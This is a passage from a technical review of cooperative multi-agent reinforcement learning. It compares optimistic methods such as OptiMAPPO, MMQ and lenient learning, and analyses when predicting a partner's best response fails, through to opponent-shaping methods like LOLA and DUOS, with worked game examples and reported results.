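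No comparison isolates the effect of taking the maximum over the partners' actions. MAA2C has the most similar actor update, but its critic doesn't take joint actions. A cleaner test, like the comparison of R2G with MASAC, would have kept Pareto-AC's critic but used the partners' current actions instead of the maximum. The strongest evidence for the maximum's effect is that friend Q-learning, which also assumes the most favourable response but has no actor, solved both versions of the Climb Game too.

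### Ignoring negative advantages

An agent can also be optimistic without searching through its partners' actions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed one line of MAPPO to create OptiMAPPO, in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. OptiMAPPO sets all negative advantages to zero before it updates the actor, so it ignores results worse than the estimate V(s). A more general form multiplies negative advantages by a number η between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary MAPPO.

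The reasoning is that an action may have done badly only because the partner hadn't yet learned its part. In the Climb Game, with both agents acting at random and V at its correct value of −3.4, the average advantages are:

| | u1 | u2 | u3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent 1, ordinary | −2.9 | −4.2 | 7.1 |
| agent 1, negatives set to zero | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| agent 2, ordinary | −2.9 | −2.2 | 5.1 |
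| agent 2, negatives set to zero | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

The −30 no longer counts against u1, but u1 still doesn't rank first for either agent. Clipping, unlike a best-response value, still weights each good outcome by how often it occurs. The ranking also depends on V. If V were 5 and both agents still acted at random, u1 would have the highest average for both (2.0, against at most 1.0 for the other actions). The agents therefore need to keep choosing u1 often until the team's average reward has risen.

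This worked in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. OptiMAPPO earned 11 per step in the Climb Game, compared with 7 for MAPPO. In the penalty game, with penalties from −25 to −100, OptiMAPPO earned 10 and MAPPO earned 2. MAPPO did reach 10 in Christianos and colleagues' experiments, so the penalty game result seems to depend on the settings, but it missed the 11 in the Climb Game in both papers. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for OptiMAPPO and MAPPO, so their comparison isolates the effect of clipping well.

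Two methods designed to improve exploration, one of which adds noise to the advantages, did no better than MAPPO in these games. This supports the view that the agents need to judge their experience differently, not just gather more of it.

Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, OptiMAPPO beat the strongest baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest. On a half-cheetah robot with six agents, performance rose steadily as η fell. Because it discards data, however, OptiMAPPO initially learned more slowly than the baselines on the robot tasks.

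These gains may not come only from better coordination. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier single-agent method that clips or reverses negative advantages to stop a policy from losing its randomness too early. Clipping could help a robot controlled by several agents for the same reason. This explanation is less of a concern in the matrix games, where the poor outcome results from the partner's behaviour.

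Their theoretical result is also limited, because it only proves that the clipped update doesn't change an optimal policy. If both agents always play u2, the update doesn't change their policy either, because they never see a positive advantage.

### Adjusting the degree of optimism

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a value between the ordinary average and the maximum. The agent imagines that the team could change its joint policy, but pays a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the current one. The best imagined value is

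V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π(a | s) · exp(βQ(s, a)),

and agent i ranks its own actions by

Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · exp(βQ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

When β is close to zero, the method ranks actions as usual. A large β favours the best response among those the partner still plays. Like ROMMEO, the method is therefore less optimistic about responses the partner rarely gives. In the Climb Game, u1 ranks first for both agents against random partners if β exceeds about 0.13. If agent 1 plays u1 in 1 per cent of rounds and u3 in the rest, u1 ranks first for agent 2 only if β exceeds about 0.92.

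The clearest test used a small grid world in which each of two agents controlled one coordinate. The best position was next to heavy penalties, and a safer one was worth less. Zhang, Li and colleagues computed all the values exactly, so learning errors could not affect the result. The agents mostly reached the safe position with the ordinary update and the best position with the optimistic update.

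They then used a version in which each agent learns values only for its own actions, without a centralised critic, to keep a ball centred on a table. Over ten runs, it scored 169.2 with the best β, compared with 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary learner's scores (4.1), so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Choosing among possible next states

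MaxMax Q-Learning (MMQ), introduced by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is fully decentralised too. An agent never sees what its partners did, but it sees the next state, which depends on their actions. If the environment is deterministic, choosing the best reachable next state amounts to choosing the partners' best response:

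Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max over s′ of [ R(s, s′) + γ · max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ].

The first maximum runs over every next state that the partners could bring about, and the second over the agent's own next action. To approximate the first one, each agent does the following:

1. Two networks take the state and the agent's action and predict a low and a high value for each coordinate of the next state (the 5th and 95th percentiles).
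2. The agent draws 15 points at random between these bounds and adds the next state that really occurred.
3. A learned reward model and the agent's own critic evaluate each candidate, and the highest result becomes the critic's target.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the best candidate is always within ε of the best reachable state, the error in Q is at most Kε/(1 − γ), where K depends on how smooth the rewards and values are. With their γ of 0.99, this is 100Kε. The proof assumes that the agent can reach the candidates, but the bounds treat each coordinate separately, so they can include combinations that no partner could produce. Zhu and colleagues suggest modelling the links between coordinates in future work.

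They compared MMQ with independent DDPG agents and with a hysteretic version, which lowers its values more slowly than it raises them. Some of the average returns over eight runs were:

| Task | MMQ | hysteretic DDPG | independent DDPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential game, 2 agents | 19.6 | 19.5 | 14.7 |
| Differential game, 5 agents | 20.4 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Navigation, penalty 0.2 | −15.7 | −19.1 | −30.9 |
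| Navigation, penalty 0.5 | −18.0 | −50.1 | −60.3 |
| Half-cheetah robot, 2 agents | −134.1 | −152.7 | −163.8 |

In the differential game, agents have to cross a wide area without reward to find a small, rich one. In navigation, two agents have to enter a target area together, and they incur a penalty if only one does. The two navigation rows are the most useful because only the penalty changes between them. When the penalty rose from 0.2 to 0.5, MMQ lost about 2 points and the other two methods lost about 30 each. On the robot, I2Q, another decentralised method, scored −135.7, almost matching MMQ.

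It is harder to tell which part of MMQ is responsible for its lead. With a single sampled candidate instead of 15, MMQ still beat the baselines in the differential game and on the robot. It also subtracts a constant from all rewards during training, which makes rarely visited states look better by comparison. This shift significantly improved its results in an ablation on the differential game, so some of its lead may come from exploration.

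### A helpful partner or a lucky reward

These methods differ most when rewards are random. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the Climb Game in which (u2, u2) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average reward is still 7, so (u1, u1), which always gives 11, is still best.

A learner that remembers only the highest reward for each of its own actions records 14 for u2 and 11 for u1, and chooses u2. It ignores both the −30 it received for u1 and the 0 it received for u2. But the −30 came from the partner's choice and will disappear once the partner plays u1, while the 0 came from chance and will recur in half of all future plays of (u2, u2).

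A critic over joint actions can separate the two. It has one entry for each joint action, and training moves each entry towards the average of its rewards, so (u2, u2) is worth 7. The agent then takes the maximum over the partner's actions only. The table compares the value of u2 when the partner also plays u2 with that of u1 when the partner also plays u1:

| Learner | u1 | u2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
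| keeps the highest reward | 11 | 14 |
| hysteretic, lowers values at a tenth of the speed | 11 | 12.7 |
| risk-seeking, learns from sampled rewards, β = 0.3 | 11 | 11.7 |
| joint critic, maximum over the partner's actions | 11 | 7 |

The risk-seeking row uses Zhang, Li and colleagues' decentralised rule, which applies the exponential to each sampled reward and so gives extra weight to the 14. Their general formula applies it to Q(s, a), which already averages over the randomness in the reward. A joint critic with the same degree of optimism would value (u2, u2) at 7.

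The joint critic still needs enough data. If the team has played (u2, u2) only twice, there is a one in four chance that both plays returned 14, and the maximum would then select that overestimate.

OptiMAPPO doesn't have this protection, although its critic is centralised, because V(s) has no separate value for each joint action. If the agents have settled on (u2, u2), V is 7. A reward of 14 gives an advantage of 7, and a reward of 0 gives −7, which is clipped to 0. The average advantage after clipping is 3.5, so the update pushes both agents further towards u2 even though u2 did no better than expected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can make their method fail and suggest adjusting η, which they leave to future work.

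MMQ is partly protected against noisy rewards, because its reward model learns the average reward for each transition before the agent takes the maximum. In a noisy version of the differential game, MMQ still found the best region in every run, although the noise was small compared with the gap between the good and the mediocre rewards. Random transitions are a bigger problem in principle. MMQ can't distinguish a next state reached by luck from one that a helpful partner brought about, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. It still did best in tests with small random movements.

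Learners without a joint critic can reduce their optimism over time. In lenient Q-learning, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, an agent has probability 1 − exp(−KT) of skipping an update that would lower an action's value. The constant K sets how lenient the agent is, and the temperature T falls each time the agent updates that action. The agent therefore starts out keeping almost only its highest rewards and ends up averaging all of them. In Wei and Luke's comparison of seven methods, Distributed Q-learning, which never lowers a value, ranked first on the ordinary Climb Game but fifth on the partly random version, where their lenient method ranked second.

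Leniency can also work with neural networks. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested it on a task in which two agents carry goods to one of two drop zones. One zone gives a reward of 0.8, and the other gives a random reward that averages 0.76. The most successful version chose the better zone in every run, but its slower cooling added about 1.7 million steps per run.

Palmer and colleagues found that in longer games, lenient learners overvalue actions that happen to get lucky rewards, but if they start averaging, the penalties for miscoordination push them back towards the safe action. Their method keeps a range of returns for each type of episode, based on episodes that ended without miscoordination, and discards episodes whose returns fall outside it. In a firefighting game based on the Climb Game, the method consistently found the best joint policy, with and without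 random rewards.

In the example above, such a range would exclude the −30 but keep both the 0 and the 14, so u2 would get its correct average of 7. This works only if the penalty for miscoordination is clearly worse than ordinary bad luck. A joint critic doesn't need that gap, because it receives the partner's action as an input.

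## When predicting a cooperative response fails

Even if a joint critic assigns the correct value to every joint action, an agent using it can still mispredict what its partner will do, because those values don't determine the partner's choice.

### Several equally good outcomes

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They earn 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The best response to either action is to match it, so a critic that predicts the best response values both actions at 10, whatever the other agent is actually doing. If both agents then choose at random, they match half the time and earn 5 on average. Three agents choosing at random would all match only a quarter of the time.

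The ordinary average works better in this game. If the partner plays A with probability p, A is worth 10p and B is worth 10(1 − p). Once chance moves p above one half, the agent has a reason to prefer A, and its shift towards A then gives the partner the same reason. Best-response weights ignore what the partner currently does, which lets a team leave a poor equilibrium but here removes the reason to prefer one action.

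Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the opposite of this game, where two agents earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. They showed that ordinary policy gradients can learn one of the two optimal solutions if each agent has its own parameters, but not if both agents share a single policy. If the shared policy picks the first action with probability α, the expected reward is 2α(1 − α), which never exceeds 0.5. Sharing parameters can therefore help agents settle on the same action when they have to match, but it rules out the best outcome when they have to differ.

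Ma and colleagues acknowledge that R2G can fail when optima tie, but they call such games "very rare in practice" and say the method is easy to adapt if the reward structure is known in advance. Near-ties cause almost the same problem when each agent has its own critic, although exact ties may well be rare. Suppose (A, A) is worth 10 and (B, B) is worth 9.9, and each critic estimates each value with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5. Each agent then ranks A first about 56 per cent of the time, and the two agents disagree about 49 per cent of the time. R2G's critics learn from the same buffer, so their errors would be partly alike and the agents would disagree less often.

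A team with a shared reward could avoid most of this by using one critic for everyone and a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first action on the list. This takes almost no extra effort if one program trains all the agents. It is less useful for agents trained separately, which may not list their actions in the same order.

Research on zero-shot coordination, where agents meet for the first time after training, looks for conventions that don't depend on such labels. One approach, other-play, trains each policy to do well with partners whose labels have been shuffled wherever the game's symmetries allow it. But *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a game in which other-play leaves two different policies tied as optimal, and they do worse when paired with each other.

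Acting in sequence works more generally. The first agent picks A or B, and the second sees the choice and matches it. Fu and colleagues build this into a policy in which each agent's action depends on the actions of the agents before it, so one policy can represent all the optimal solutions, even in a version of their game with many agents. However, every agent has to broadcast its action to those after it. Leader-follower training, as in Bi-AC, avoids these messages if both agents can compute the leader's choice from the same state.

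Agents can also communicate only some of the time. *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* (2026) considers teams whose members each play an equilibrium strategy, which may not be the best one for the team. It develops methods for deciding when they should communicate to rule out bad equilibria.

A team could also use predicted responses early in training and the partners' current policies later. The first phase would lead the agents out of a poor equilibrium, and the second would restore the signal that breaks ties between equally good actions. In the Climb Game, switching would do no harm once both agents play u1, because (u1, u1) is also an equilibrium under the ordinary average.

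But current or stored behaviour is not always a good tie-breaker. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) examines teams that learn from a fixed set of past experience, using games such as one where the reward is the product of two agents' actions. If actions lie between −1 and 1, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) tie for the highest reward. An agent that learns from its partner's stored actions increases its own action if their average is positive and decreases it if the average is negative. If agent 1's stored actions average 0.2 and agent 2's average −0.2, agent 1 moves to −1 and agent 2 moves to 1, which gives the lowest possible reward.

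### When more than one partner has to switch

A joint plan for two agents only requires agent 2's best response to agent 1, but with three agents, agent 2's best action may also depend on agent 3, which hasn't acted yet. Suppose three agents each choose G or L. The team earns 10 points if all choose G and 5 if all choose L. If their choices differ, the team loses one point for each agent that chose G.

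If all three agents currently play L and agent 1 considers G, R2G uses each partner's central actor to predict a response. Given G from agent 1 and L from agent 3, agent 2's central actor chooses L, because L would earn −1 and G would earn −2. Agent 3's central actor chooses L for the same reason. Agent 1's switch to G is therefore worth −1, while staying at L is worth 5. A search over both partners' actions together would find that all three agents playing G earns 10.

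The table gives agent 1's values for two kinds of partner behaviour, assuming exact critics and central actors:

| Assumed reply | G, partners play L | L, partners play L | G, partners random | L, partners random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| current actions | −1 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| one round of separate best responses | −1 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| joint best response | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The random case is more troubling. The ordinary average favours G, so agents that start at random would head for the best outcome, but predicting each partner's response separately makes them favour L. When agent 1 considers L, each partner's best response is L whatever the third agent does, so the prediction changes any mixture of partner actions to L for both. When agent 1 considers G, the prediction corrects no mixture, because if one partner proposes G and the other L, the two central actors just swap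 these actions.

If each partner plays G with probability q, the ordinary average favours G once q exceeds about 0.44, but with one round of separate responses q has to exceed about 0.76. Further rounds don't help a team that starts with everyone playing L. Agent 1's own central actor also responds to its partners' L with L, so in the second round the partners respond to L from everyone.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker with more than two players. They expect it to hold in most games because importance tends to be mutual, so if agent 2's action matters a lot to agent 1, agent 2's central actor should also pay attention to agent 1. In this example the three agents are interchangeable, so importance is perfectly mutual, but the prediction still fails because two responses have to change at the same time.

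PR2 would do better here because it trains one model of all the partners' actions together. With an exact critic and a temperature of 1, that model gives almost all its weight to (G, G) when agent 1 considers G. Pareto-AC's search over joint actions would also find the 10. A third option is to predict the partners' responses in order, choosing agent 2's response based on how agent 3 will respond to it. All three remedies become harder as teams grow, because the number of joint actions grows and errors accumulate over long chains of predictions.

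### Finding the good outcome and estimating its value

A critic can't predict a response to a joint action whose reward it has never learned. Suppose agents in the Climb Game have tried every joint action except (u1, u1), which still has its starting estimate of 0. Agent 2's best-response values are then 0 for u1, 7 for u2 and 5 for u3. Agent 1's values are 0, 7 and 6. Both choose u2 and earn 7, as ordinary learners do.

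If two agents with three actions each keep exploring by choosing at random in one step out of ten, each plays u1 in one step out of 30, and both play it together about once in 900 steps. Five such agents would try a particular joint action about once in 24 million steps. Starting all estimates above the highest possible reward makes untried joint actions attractive, which works well when the estimates are stored in a table. In a neural network, updates for other joint actions tend to lower these estimates too, often before the agents have tried the actions.

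A team that learns only from stored data can't explore. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* includes a game in which agents must choose the same action to do well, and shows that more variety in the stored actions can make the learned policies worse. An agent that averages over varied partner actions learns a compromise that suits none of them. A best-response critic, however, would need more variety, because the data has to include the good joint action.

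Once the critic has data, taking the maximum creates a different problem, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Suppose every possible reply is worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 0.8 with three replies, 2.5 with 100, and 4.6 with the 262,144 combinations of replies from nine partners with four actions each.

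Valuing each action by the highest estimate among the other agents' possible replies can rank a worse action above a better one. Suppose the critic correctly values the best reply to action A at 5, while action B has 100 possible replies that are all worth 3. If the critic's estimates for B have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of them will average about 5.5. The agent will tend to choose B because the critic is less certain about it.

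In longer games, the inflated values also enter the critic's targets. If each maximum is too high by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the excess can build up to almost 10 points.

A single learner often corrects an overestimate by trying the action and receiving less reward than predicted. In a team of two, an agent can play only its own half of an overestimated joint action. If its partner's critic doesn't contain the same error, the partner won't play the other half, and the estimate may stay wrong for a long time. A shared critic would at least lead both agents to test the same joint action.

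R2G's central actor has the same weakness, even though it doesn't compare a list of replies. It learns by moving towards actions that the critic values more highly, so it also moves towards actions that the critic overestimates. A standard precaution in single-agent learning is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. Another precaution is to limit the prediction to replies that the partner has given, as ROMMEO does through its record of past actions.

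### Responses that the partner can't carry out

During training, a response model can use information that the partner won't have later, such as the full state and the other agents' actions.

Suppose a coin toss decides the state and only agent 1 sees it. Each agent chooses A or B, and the team earns 10 points if they match. The team earns one more point if agent 1 plays A on heads or B on tails. Their best strategy is to agree on one action and always play it, which earns 10.5 points on average.

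With predicted best responses, agent 1 acts as if its partner will always match it. On heads A is then worth 11 and B 10, and on tails the reverse, so agent 1 follows the coin. Agent 2 sees neither the coin nor agent 1's action, so it can match only half the time however long it trains, and the team earns 6 on average. The ordinary average avoids this mistake if the partner already plays A consistently, because on tails A is then worth 10 and B only 1.

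Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes both the agents' histories and the true state, which avoids the bias of critics based on the state alone. This remedy applies to methods that average over the partners' actions, but it would not be enough for a method that takes the maximum, because the predicted partner could still choose different actions for heads and tails. The response model has to use only the partner's history and give the same response in all the situations that the partner can't tell apart. Alternatively, agent 1 can send the partner a message about the coin.

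Standard tests may not reveal this weakness. Lyu and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks often hide little information from the agents, and the two small games in which R2G did best hide none.

### Partners trained in a different way

The critic predicts the responses of a partner that is still learning. After training, the partner's policy may be fixed, and it may come from another algorithm or training run. If an agent in the Climb Game plays u1 with a partner that settled on u2, the team loses 30 points every time. Switching to u2 in advance isn't safe either, because a partner that plays u1 would cause the same loss.

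If agent 2 meets a stranger that is equally likely to have learned u1 or u2, its average payoff is −9.5 for u1, −11.5 for u2 and 0 for u3. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses two standards that select different actions in such cases. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium with the highest payoff, which here means playing u1. The maximin standard selects the action with the best worst-case payoff, which is u3.

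If the two agents will meet repeatedly, agent 2 can play u3 once, see what its partner does and match it from then on. Agent 2 gives up at most 11 points in the first round and avoids the penalty. Self-play training does not encourage a response model to learn this test, because its partner always cooperates. PR2's mixed pairs never reached the high peak, which suggests that the problem occurs even when the partner is still learning.

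Training with varied partners can teach agents to identify whom they are playing with. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Each agent was a sequence model, a network that takes the whole history of the episode as input. It received no label for its opponent, yet it quickly adapted to the best response within a single episode. It based its predictions on the opponent's moves so far, so it did not assume that the opponent was helpful.

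### Partners with different goals

An agent that predicts other agents' responses from its own rewards will expect them all to help it. Suppose agent 1 can invest in a joint project or stay out, and staying out leaves both agents with 0. If agent 1 invests, agent 2 can share the proceeds, which leaves each with 5, or keep them, which leaves agent 1 with −2 and agent 2 with 10. PR2's formula, applied to agent 1's critic, predicts that agent 2 will share and values the investment at close to 5. But if agent 2 is self-interested, it will keep the proceeds, so the investment is worth −2 to agent 1.

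R2G would predict this correctly because it uses agent 2's own critic. That prediction would lead agent 1 to stay out, so both agents would earn 0 instead of the 5 they could each have had.

If the game is repeated, agent 1 can do better by investing only as long as agent 2 shares. Agent 2 then has a reason to share, because keeping the proceeds once would end the investments. A response model that predicts a single action can't represent this reason, because it depends on how agent 1 will behave in later rounds. Agent 1 would need to know how its whole policy affects what agent 2 learns.

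### Predicting a learning step: LOLA

LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, makes that kind of prediction. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the opponent's step size. Agent 1 thus evaluates its policy as if the opponent had already taken one ordinary learning step, and that step depends on θ₁. With the usual approximation for small steps, agent 1's update becomes

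δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is its own step size. The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect the opponent's learning, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much agent 1 would gain from that. The opponent's learning follows V₂, its own return, so the forecast doesn't assume a shared goal.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. The policies could depend on both players' previous actions. With exact gradients, pairs of ordinary learners earned −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA learners earned −1.06. Most LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. When the gradients were estimated from sampled games, the LOLA pairs earned −1.17.

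LOLA agents cooperated less when they lacked access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested them in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those that had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour did so about 60 per cent of the time, and ordinary learners took coins of either colour.

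In a team, LOLA's forecast turns out to be much less useful. If both agents have the same return V, the second term of the update equals

½ · δη · ∇₁‖∇₂V‖².

LOLA's correction moves agent 1 towards policies that give its partner a steeper slope, whether or not that slope leads to the best joint outcome. In Max of Two Quadratics, each hill is a sum of one term for each agent, so on either hill the partner's slope doesn't depend on agent 1's action. With deterministic policies and exact gradients, the correction is therefore zero, and LOLA agents that start at (0, 0) go to the low peak. In the Climb Game, if both agents start from random softmax policies, the correction pushes both hardest towards u2.

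Best-response predictions are better for choosing a good equilibrium in a team. When a partner is self-interested and needs a reason to cooperate, LOLA's forecast works better, because an agent can use it to predict that exploiting the partner will make the partner less cooperative.

### Opponent shaping after LOLA

Later researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for methods that deliberately influence what other agents learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) names three limitations of LOLA: it assumes the opponent's learning rule is known, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's update. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, one of several refinements that keep LOLA's explicit forecast. M-FOS instead treats a long series of the opponent's updates as a single game and learns by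 trial and error how to influence them.

LOLA also requires too much computation for language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore used Advantage Alignment, which multiplies an agent's past advantages by its opponent's current one. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning on three two-player games: a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. In all three, the models became greedy, although they had started with some tendency to cooperate. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned a higher combined payoff, and a new learner trained against a fixed copy of one failed to exploit it.

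Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' advantages during training, but the trained model doesn't. It assumes that the opponent chooses actions through a softmax over its own Q-values. PR2's response model has the same form but uses the agent's Q-values instead of the opponent's.

Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to shape each other without any such formula. Their agents played half their episodes against fixed strategies and half against other learners. The agents became good at adapting within an episode, so an opponent could extort them by making cooperation their best reply and then taking more than its share. When two of these agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. The agents defected when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or removed the fixed strategies, so cooperation depended on their having to work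 out what kind of partner they had.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) is the research closest to the problem of poor equilibria. It tests Meta-MAPG, which accounts for the agent's own updates and its peers' over several future learning steps. In a Stag Hunt, pairs of learners started from 441 combinations of policies. They learned to hunt the stag together from 27.0 per cent of these starting points with ordinary policy gradients, and from 42.6 per cent with Meta-MAPG.

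In an ablation, correcting only for the agent's own learning gave the same success rate as ordinary gradients, while correcting only for its peers' learning kept the full gain. Strengthening the correction raised the share of successful starting points to 62.8 per cent. A control with larger ordinary steps did not improve, so the gain didn't come from faster learning.

Shcherbinin and colleagues' theory requires the correction to point towards the desired equilibrium, which it did for most starting points in Stag Hunt. The correction must also remain nonzero at an equilibrium, which is possible in Stag Hunt because the players have separate payoffs. In a team with a shared reward, the correction vanishes at an equilibrium where every agent's gradient is zero, because the partner's predicted learning step is also zero. Their result therefore doesn't show that predicting learning steps would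 help a team escape such an equilibrium once it has settled there.

One proposal is to switch the peer correction off once the agents are near the right equilibrium, because leaving it on can shift the point where learning stops. In Stag Hunt, switching it off made no measurable difference. The results were much weaker with neural networks. In a task from Overcooked, the median return was zero for every method, and one run out of 25 accounted for most of the peer correction's higher average. None of the 25 runs that switched the correction off at a fixed time succeeded.

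*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) predicts how an agent's actions will change its opponent's beliefs over several steps and adjusts the agent's policy accordingly. It improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed interests, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the quality of the critic and the scale of the gradients.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written update with a learned one. Its method, DUOS, trains a network to adjust an agent's policy after each match so that the agent earns as much as possible over its lifetime. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observations from its matches. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4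 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the ordinary learners cooperated in only 14.1 per cent, so the changes in DUOS's policy over time had evidently shaped what they learned. Two copies of DUOS reached almost complete cooperation with each other.

DUOS had the highest average score among the methods that played all five games in a tournament, but two of the games show the limits of shaping. In Chicken, where each player can swerve or drive straight, two rival methods had learned to drive straight. DUOS didn't give way to them, so their games mostly ended in crashes. In Stag Hunt, DUOS came fifth even though it outscored each opponent it played. A player can outscore its opponent only when the opponent hunts the stag alone, and the pair then misses the best joint outcome. Lee and colleagues had trained DUOS on the Prisoner's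 Dilemma, and training it on Stag Hunt itself closed most of the gap.

### Conditions, effects and remedies

| Condition | Effect on the prediction | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several joint actions are equally good, or nearly so | Each agent expects to be matched, and they choose different ones | One critic with a fixed tie rule, acting in sequence, or a return to current policies late in training |
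| Several partners have to switch together | Separate responses undervalue the switch | A model of the partners' joint response, or a search over their joint actions |
| The team has rarely tried the good joint action | The critic doesn't know its value | Exploration by all agents at once, or high starting estimates |
| The critic's estimates are noisy | The highest estimate is too high | Two critics, or a limit to replies the partner has given |
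| The partner lacks information | The agent expects a response that the partner can't carry out | A response model limited to the partner's own history, or communication |
| The partner learned elsewhere | The agent's half of a good plan incurs a penalty | Training with varied partners, or a safe first move to observe them |
| The partner has different goals | The agent expects help that doesn't come | Predictions from the partner's own critic and, in repeated games, opponent shaping |
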